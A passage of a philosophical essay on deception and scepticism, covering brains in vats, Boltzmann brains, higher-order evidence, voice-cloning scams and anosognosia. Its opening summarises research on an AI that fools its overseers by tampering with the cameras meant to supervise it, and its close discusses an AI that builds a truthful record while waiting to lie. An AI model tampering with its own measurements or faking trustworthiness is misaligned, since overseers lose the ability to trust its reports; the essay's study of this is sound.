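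Gwern compares the psychic with an AI that gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. AI researchers face a version of this problem when an AI controls the sensors that people use to supervise it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. Its owners train it to take actions after which the cameras show the diamond in place, but it could achieve this by putting a picture in front of the camera while a thief takes the diamond. The AI might contain the information that the diamond has gone, so Christiano and his colleagues looked for a way to train it to report this. But training might instead teach it to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe, and the two kinds of answer would match in every case the owners could check. Fabien Roger and colleagues built test cases in "Benchmarks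 for Detecting Measurement Tampering" (2023). Their methods for telling real success from tampered measurements beat simple alternatives on most of the test cases but still made mistakes.

### The feeling of having checked

Every test ends with the witness judging whether it has succeeded. A deceiver with access to her brain could change that judgement, as Descartes' demon could, without having to factor anything or find out how the coin had landed.

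Something like this happens in dreams without any deceiver. In a false awakening, a person dreams that she has woken up, and may dream of getting dressed and starting her day without doubting that she is awake. If she does wonder whether she is awake, she may look around the bedroom, decide everything is normal and carry on dreaming.

A dream can also produce the result a dreamer is testing for. In "A Study of Dreams" (1913), the Dutch psychiatrist Frederik van Eeden described hitting a wine glass with his fist to see what would happen. It stayed whole, but when he looked a little later it was broken, "like an actor who misses his cue". Van Eeden knew he was dreaming, so he noticed the delay. A dreamer with impaired judgement might have seen the glass break when she hit it and concluded that she was awake.

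The American doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar experience with ether in an 1870 lecture. As he breathed it in, he felt he had discovered the truth behind everything, and he wrote it down before the feeling faded. The note read, "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout." Gwern alludes to this line as an example of what someone might bring back from DMT instead of a prime number.

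Holmes discovered his mistake because the ether wore off while the note remained. If the ether had never worn off, he could have reread the note every day and found it just as profound.

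## Should the possibility of deception reduce trust in ordinary evidence?

No test rules out a deception that never lapses. Sceptics conclude that people have no good reason to believe in the ordinary world at all, let alone in giants. Their arguments use a sceptical hypothesis, meaning a story on which most of a person's experience is misleading. Susanna Rinard (2019), in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, gives a version about a brain in a vat:

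1. A person's basic evidence about the world around her is how it appears.
2. If she were a brain in a vat with the same experiences, the world would appear just as it does now. So the appearances favour neither possibility.
3. Apart from the appearances, neither possibility deserves more belief than the other.
4. So she isn't justified in believing that she is not a brain in a vat.
5. She knows that a brain in a vat can't be standing in a churchyard. If she can't justifiably reject the vat, she can't justifiably believe that she is standing in a churchyard either.

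By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is one, as it was for the barrister who could argue anything, so the odds don't change however long she looks at the gravestones.

### The ordinary world as the better explanation

Jonathan Vogel, in "Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation" (1990), argues that we have more reason to believe in the ordinary world than in a computer simulation of it, because the ordinary world explains our experience more simply. For example, nobody sees two gravestones in exactly the same place. In the ordinary world this needs no special law, since two solid objects can't occupy the same place. In a computer, each gravestone is a record with an entry for its position, and two records could have the same entry, so the programmers would have to add a rule to prevent it.

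Matthew Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that Vogel overlooks the gap between having a property and appearing to have it. Being square isn't enough to make a stone look square. The ordinary explanation also needs light, eyes and a brain, and with these included it may no longer be simpler than the skeptical one.

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, accepts that simpler hypotheses are more probable, but concludes that simplicity favours the ordinary world only slightly over any particular sceptical rival. The simplest world contains no convincing simulations. A more complex one contains a simulation, the next contains a simulation inside a simulation, and so on without end. If each level is 10 per cent less probable than the one before, the simplest world has a probability of only 10 per cent, and the others share the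 remaining 90 per cent.

Michael Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues instead that a brain in a vat probably wouldn't have experiences like ours. He programmed a computer to generate 200 images by filling a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, and all of them looked like static. Most experiences a computer could give a brain would be just as meaningless.

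Scientists wouldn't choose experiences at random, but Huemer thinks that only a narrow range of scientists would produce a life like ours. They would have to want to simulate a rather dull life instead of a blissful or thrilling one. Their equipment would have to run without noticeable faults or delays. They would also have to write an enormous program in which nobody ever noticed a bug.

A sceptic can add all this to the hypothesis by supposing that the scientists want exactly this life and have perfect equipment. The hypothesis then predicts our experience perfectly, but it is less probable to begin with. Suppose one vat in a million would give its brain a life like ours. If someone is in a vat of some kind, the probability that she would have her experience is one in a million. Specifying exactly that kind of vat makes her experience certain but also makes the hypothesis a million times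 less probable at the start, so the odds that she is in a vat end up the same.

The hypothesis that we reliably perceive an ordinary world doesn't predict the details of anyone's experience either, since a creature with reliable senses could be an octopus, with very different experiences from ours. Huemer replies that he relies only on broad features of experience, such as seeming to see lasting objects. Anyone who reliably perceives a world of lasting objects will have such experiences. A brain in a vat doesn't perceive the vat, even though the vat is also a lasting object.

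The weak point is how Huemer counts possibilities. When he has no reason to favour any of them, he treats them as equally likely, but the result can depend on how he describes them. In his example, a 100-mile journey took between one and two hours. If all durations are equally likely, the chance that it took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But the traveller's speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and if all speeds are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration. But nobody knows what would explain the purposes of scientists outside our world, and perhaps most of them would be curious about dull lives. So Huemer gives a reason to favour the ordinary world, but it is hard to say how strong that reason is.

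His argument also helps less against a ten-second apparition, which needs far less equipment and which someone might have an obvious motive to fake.

### Experience as a reason in itself

James Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, thinks that experience alone can give us some justification for ordinary beliefs. If it looks to someone as though she has a hand, she has some justification for believing that she has one, and she doesn't first need a reason to think that her eyes work or that she isn't a brain in a vat. Evidence that something is wrong can defeat this justification. Pryor calls this view dogmatism. He doesn't expect it to persuade a sceptic, and aims only to satisfy the rest of us that our beliefs are justified.

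Roger White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that she does need independent justification for rejecting the alternatives. Part of his case comes from probability theory. Take the hypothesis that she is a handless brain in a vat to which it seems that it has hands. This predicts that she will seem to see hands, so seeing them can't count against it. Some invented numbers show what happens:

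| | Before she looks | After she seems to see hands |
|---|---|---|
| She has hands and seems to see them | 90% | 94.7% |
| She is a handless brain in a vat and seems to see hands | 5% | 5.3% |
| She does not seem to see hands | 5% | 0% |

Looking has made it slightly more probable that she is this kind of brain in a vat. She is now 94.7 per cent confident that she has hands, which is no more than her earlier 95 per cent confidence that she wasn't such a brain. The same limit holds whatever numbers she starts with, so she can be confident about her hands only if she was already confident that she wasn't in the vat.

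Brian Miller (2016), in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, replies that this calculation assumes she learns only how things look. According to Pryor, her experience also directly justifies the belief that she has hands. If it raises the probability that she has hands to 98 per cent, the probability that she is a handless brain can be at most 2 per cent. This shows that dogmatism is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. But dogmatism is hard to accept because an experience that a brain in a vat would also have is supposed to make it less probable that she is one, and Miller's reply doesn't explain why it should.

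The dispute matters less for the witness who sees a giant over the hills. Even on Pryor's view, her experience justifies her belief only if she has no particular reason to doubt it, and such a sight gives her several reasons.

### What someone who sees has that a victim lacks

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. Someone who sees a churchyard knows that it is there, so this fact is part of her evidence, and it contradicts the vat hypothesis. A brain in a vat that seems to see a churchyard doesn't know that one is there, so it has less evidence than she does, although it can't tell. Disjunctivists make a similar claim about experience itself, but Williamson's argument doesn't depend on theirs.

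A sceptic will object that Williamson assumes people know things about the world, which is the point in dispute. Williamson accepts that he can't convince someone who has already given up ordinary beliefs. Rinard quotes his remark that philosophical treatments of scepticism are "better at prevention than at cure".

Many philosophers think that a deceived person who carefully follows her experience is as reasonable as someone who really sees what she seems to see. Williamson replies that the deceived person's belief is not justified, though she has an excellent excuse for it. But his account doesn't help a witness work out whether she is being deceived. If she reasons that she has seen a giant and therefore has good evidence for one, someone fooled by hidden projectors could reason in the same way.

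### A doubt that destroys its own grounds

Cosmologists face a version of the sceptic's problem. If the universe lasts long enough, random fluctuations should occasionally assemble a brain with false memories of a whole life. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain. According to some otherwise plausible theories, such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, even if we count only observers with exactly the same memories.

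In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2017) considers an astronomer who detects radiation left over from the Big Bang. If it were only a random fluctuation, it would almost certainly disappear at once, so she checks by waiting a second and looking again. It is still there. But in a universe full of random fluctuations, almost everyone who remembers waiting and looking again has a memory that arose by chance, so her check proves nothing.

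The same problem affects her physics. If her memories arose by chance, so did everything she thinks she knows about the universe, including the theory that made her suspect she was a Boltzmann brain. Carroll calls such theories "cognitively unstable", because nobody can believe one and also have good reason to believe it. He recommends giving them a prior of zero or very close to it, though he admits that one of them could still be true.

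The physicist Don Page, in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), thinks that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject the theory that nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains. Random fluctuations would give most Boltzmann brains chaotic experiences. Suppose there are 1,000 possible orderly observations and a million chaotic ones. If all observers are ordinary, a particular orderly observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If nearly all observers are Boltzmann brains, its probability is about 1 in 1,001,000. Making that observation therefore favours the theory that all observers are ordinary by about 1,000 to 1.

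This works only if a theory becomes less credible by predicting many observers unlike us. Carroll doubts that it does, and gives an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they existed, nearly all the intelligent observers in the solar system would be Jovians. By Page's kind of reasoning, our being human would lower the chance that they exist to less than 1 per cent, even though nobody had looked for them. Carroll therefore compares only observers who have exactly our data, which removes Page's advantage.

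The disagreement continues in McQueen and Müller's joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (2026). One of them argues that treating first-person states, rather than an external world, as fundamental can solve the problem, while the other raises objections.

Rinard thinks that scepticism about the external world also undermines itself. If the argument about the vat is good, so is a parallel argument about the past. Scientists could give a brain false memories of a long life and keep it alive for only a minute. Someone who can't reject that possibility can't trust her memory. But following a long argument requires remembering its earlier steps, so she can't trust long arguments either. The argument that led her to this conclusion was itself long, so she now believes something that she also believes she shouldn't, which Rinard considers irrational.

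Rinard doesn't claim to have found the mistake in the sceptic's argument. A being that could hold the whole argument in mind at once wouldn't need to rely on memory, and so might accept it without this problem. A sceptic might also say that she assumes our ordinary beliefs only to show that they lead to their own rejection. That is a fair tactic, but the sceptic still has to trust her own reasoning to reach the conclusion.

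The witness faces a similar difficulty if she suspects that a powerful being is deceiving her. She suspects this because she saw a giant and has read about what scientists can do to brains. If the being has fabricated all her experience, it also fabricated what she read, and she has lost her reasons for believing in it. So she can't use this evidence to justify doubting everything, though she can use it to justify doubting what she saw that morning, as long as she still trusts most of what she knew before.

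### The pilot who feels fine

The possibility that someone is a brain in a vat is not new, and nothing has happened to make it more likely. Evidence that something has affected her mind can give her a new reason for doubt. Rinard describes Candace, who works through a long proof correctly and then learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false memories. She no longer has the steps in mind and only seems to remember going through them. Rinard thinks Candace should suspend judgement about the conclusion until she has another reason to believe it.

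Adam Elga's "Lucky to Be Rational" (2008) introduced a case in which a lack of oxygen threatens someone's reasoning. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then notices that she is flying high enough for thin air to impair her thinking. Her calculation seems clear, but people short of oxygen often feel fine while making serious mistakes.

Suppose that half the pilots at this altitude are impaired. Those who are get such calculations right 60 per cent of the time, and the others get them right 99 per cent of the time. If she can't tell which group she is in, her confidence should be:

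0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 99% = 79.5%

A one-in-five chance of running out of fuel is a good reason to land somewhere nearer. Repeating the calculation won't help much, because the pilot would be using the same brain. Putting on an oxygen mask or reading the figures to a controller on the ground would help more.

David Christensen, in "Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), sharpens the problem with a logic puzzle. If all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then Ferdinand is not a bull. Someone works this out and is sure of it, then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes most people get such puzzles wrong. Christensen thinks she should become much less confident, even if the drug has had no effect on her.

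Other philosophers disagree, because the drug has nothing to do with bulls and it still follows from what she was told that Ferdinand is not a bull. If she reasoned correctly, she has as good a reason for her answer as anyone could have. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that a person who ignores such a warning can still know her conclusion, although ignoring warnings is a bad habit. Christensen accepts that his own view has a drawback, since it requires someone to doubt something that logically follows from what she knows. He thinks this kind of evidence can force even a perfect reasoner to fall short of some ideal of rationality.

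The case for lowering confidence is stronger for anyone who has to act. Impaired pilots also think they did their calculations correctly, so the pilot can't follow the rule "trust your calculation if you did it correctly". She can follow the rule "don't rely on calculations made at this altitude without oxygen", although she may fail to remember or apply it if she is badly impaired.

### Estimating the chance of deception

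Between the bare possibility of a vat and a warning about a drug lie cases where someone might be deceiving a person about a particular thing. A rough estimate of how likely this is has three factors:

chance of deception = chance that a capable agent exists × chance that it has access to you × chance that it would target this belief

The second factor assumes that the agent exists, and the third assumes that it also has access. Huemer asks similar questions about his scientists' equipment, skill and purposes, but he doesn't need to ask about access because they already have the brain.

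Suppose a woman gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like her brother and says he urgently needs money. The FTC warns about this kind of scam. The table gives invented chances for a single month. In the table, "access" means that a scammer has her number and a recording of her brother's voice.

| | Urgent request for money, before voice cloning | Urgent request for money, after voice cloning | Call about dinner, after voice cloning |
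|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can imitate her brother perfectly | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | Certain |
| That person has access to her | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| That person would fake this call | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Chance of a fake call** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 10,000,000** |
| Chance of a genuine call | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| **Odds that the call is genuine** | **1,000 to 1** | **1 to 1** | **1,000,000 to 1** |

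When voice cloning arrives, the first factor rises from 1 in 1,000 to certainty. That alone reduces the odds that the request for money is genuine from 1,000:1 to 1:1. The call about dinner is still almost certainly genuine, because hardly anyone would bother to fake it. A new method of deception therefore gives her a reason to check requests for money, but not to doubt every call.

She can check the request by calling her brother on a number she already has. If he confirms that he called, and a scammer could intercept her call only one time in 100, the odds that the request was genuine rise from even to 100 to 1.

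In practice, the other factors might change too. As the software got cheaper, more scammers would use it, so it would be more likely that one of them had access to her. They might also start faking calls that weren't worth the effort before.

The estimate works the same way for more extreme technology. If scientists learned to write detailed memories into human brains, the first factor would rise from almost zero. But if the method required surgery, most people could still trust their memory of breakfast, because nobody would have had access to their brains. Someone with a brain implant would have more reason to worry.

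If a being can fill the sky, the first two factors are close to one for everybody, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what the being wants. It might have good reasons to mislead people about its own nature but few reasons to mislead them about everyday matters, such as what they ate for breakfast. But the witness can only guess at its motives. A deceiver might also want to influence her estimate, since people who think deception is unlikely will check less.

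### Trusting another mind over your own

Brain damage does prevent some people from noticing their own impairments. After a stroke in the right half of the brain, a person may be unable to move her left arm and yet insist that nothing is wrong with it, a condition called anosognosia. The psychiatrist William Lishman, in his textbook *Organic Psychiatry*, described a woman who said that her motionless arm belonged to her daughter. When someone pointed out her own wedding ring on its hand, she said that her daughter had borrowed it.

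Evidence may not help for long. In 1995, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran reported putting cold water into the left ear of a woman with this condition, because earlier work had shown that this could briefly restore awareness. She then admitted that her arm was paralysed and had been for days. Hours later, she remembered the cold water but said she had told him that both arms were fine.

A patient who could reason about her condition as an outsider would trust her doctor. Suppose that people who have had this kind of stroke and feel that their arm works are wrong one time in ten. The odds of paralysis are then 1 to 9. If a doctor is 10,000 times more likely to say that an arm is paralysed when it is than when it isn't, the doctor's statement raises those odds to about 1,100 to 1. But the stroke may also prevent her from reasoning this way about herself.

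In 2009 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if everybody had a fault like this. He imagined an AI that had been closely inspected and seemed to have neither the fault nor any intention to deceive. It had said it was 99 per cent sure a couple of hundred times and had been wrong only twice. It then said it was 99.9 per cent sure of something that it thought human brains were built to deny. Yudkowsky asked what was the craziest thing it could say that you would believe, accepting that the AI was the sane one.

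If the AI is right about the fault, its claim will seem absurd even if it is true, so the feeling of absurdity is only weak evidence against it. But appealing to a fault is also a reason for suspicion, because anyone, including a cult leader, can defend a false claim by saying that people who reject it have something wrong with them.

The AI's record is only moderately helpful. Two mistakes in 200 statements are consistent with 99 per cent accuracy, but showing 99.9 per cent accuracy would take thousands of cases. People could also presumably check those earlier statements, whereas this one concerns something they can't see. An AI that told the truth while waiting for a chance to lie would have the same record. Yudkowsky's AI has also passed an inspection for signs of deceit, so how far to believe it depends largely on how good that inspection was.

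The safest claims to believe are those whose consequences people can check in some other way. One reader of Yudkowsky's post taped his right arm to his chair and finished typing his comment with his left hand, to prove that his left arm wasn't paralysed. This would be a good test if he alone had a fault that hid paralysis from him, because other people could see whether he had posted the comment. If everyone had the fault, they might all imagine the same comment, and they would need to ask something without the fault, such as the AI.
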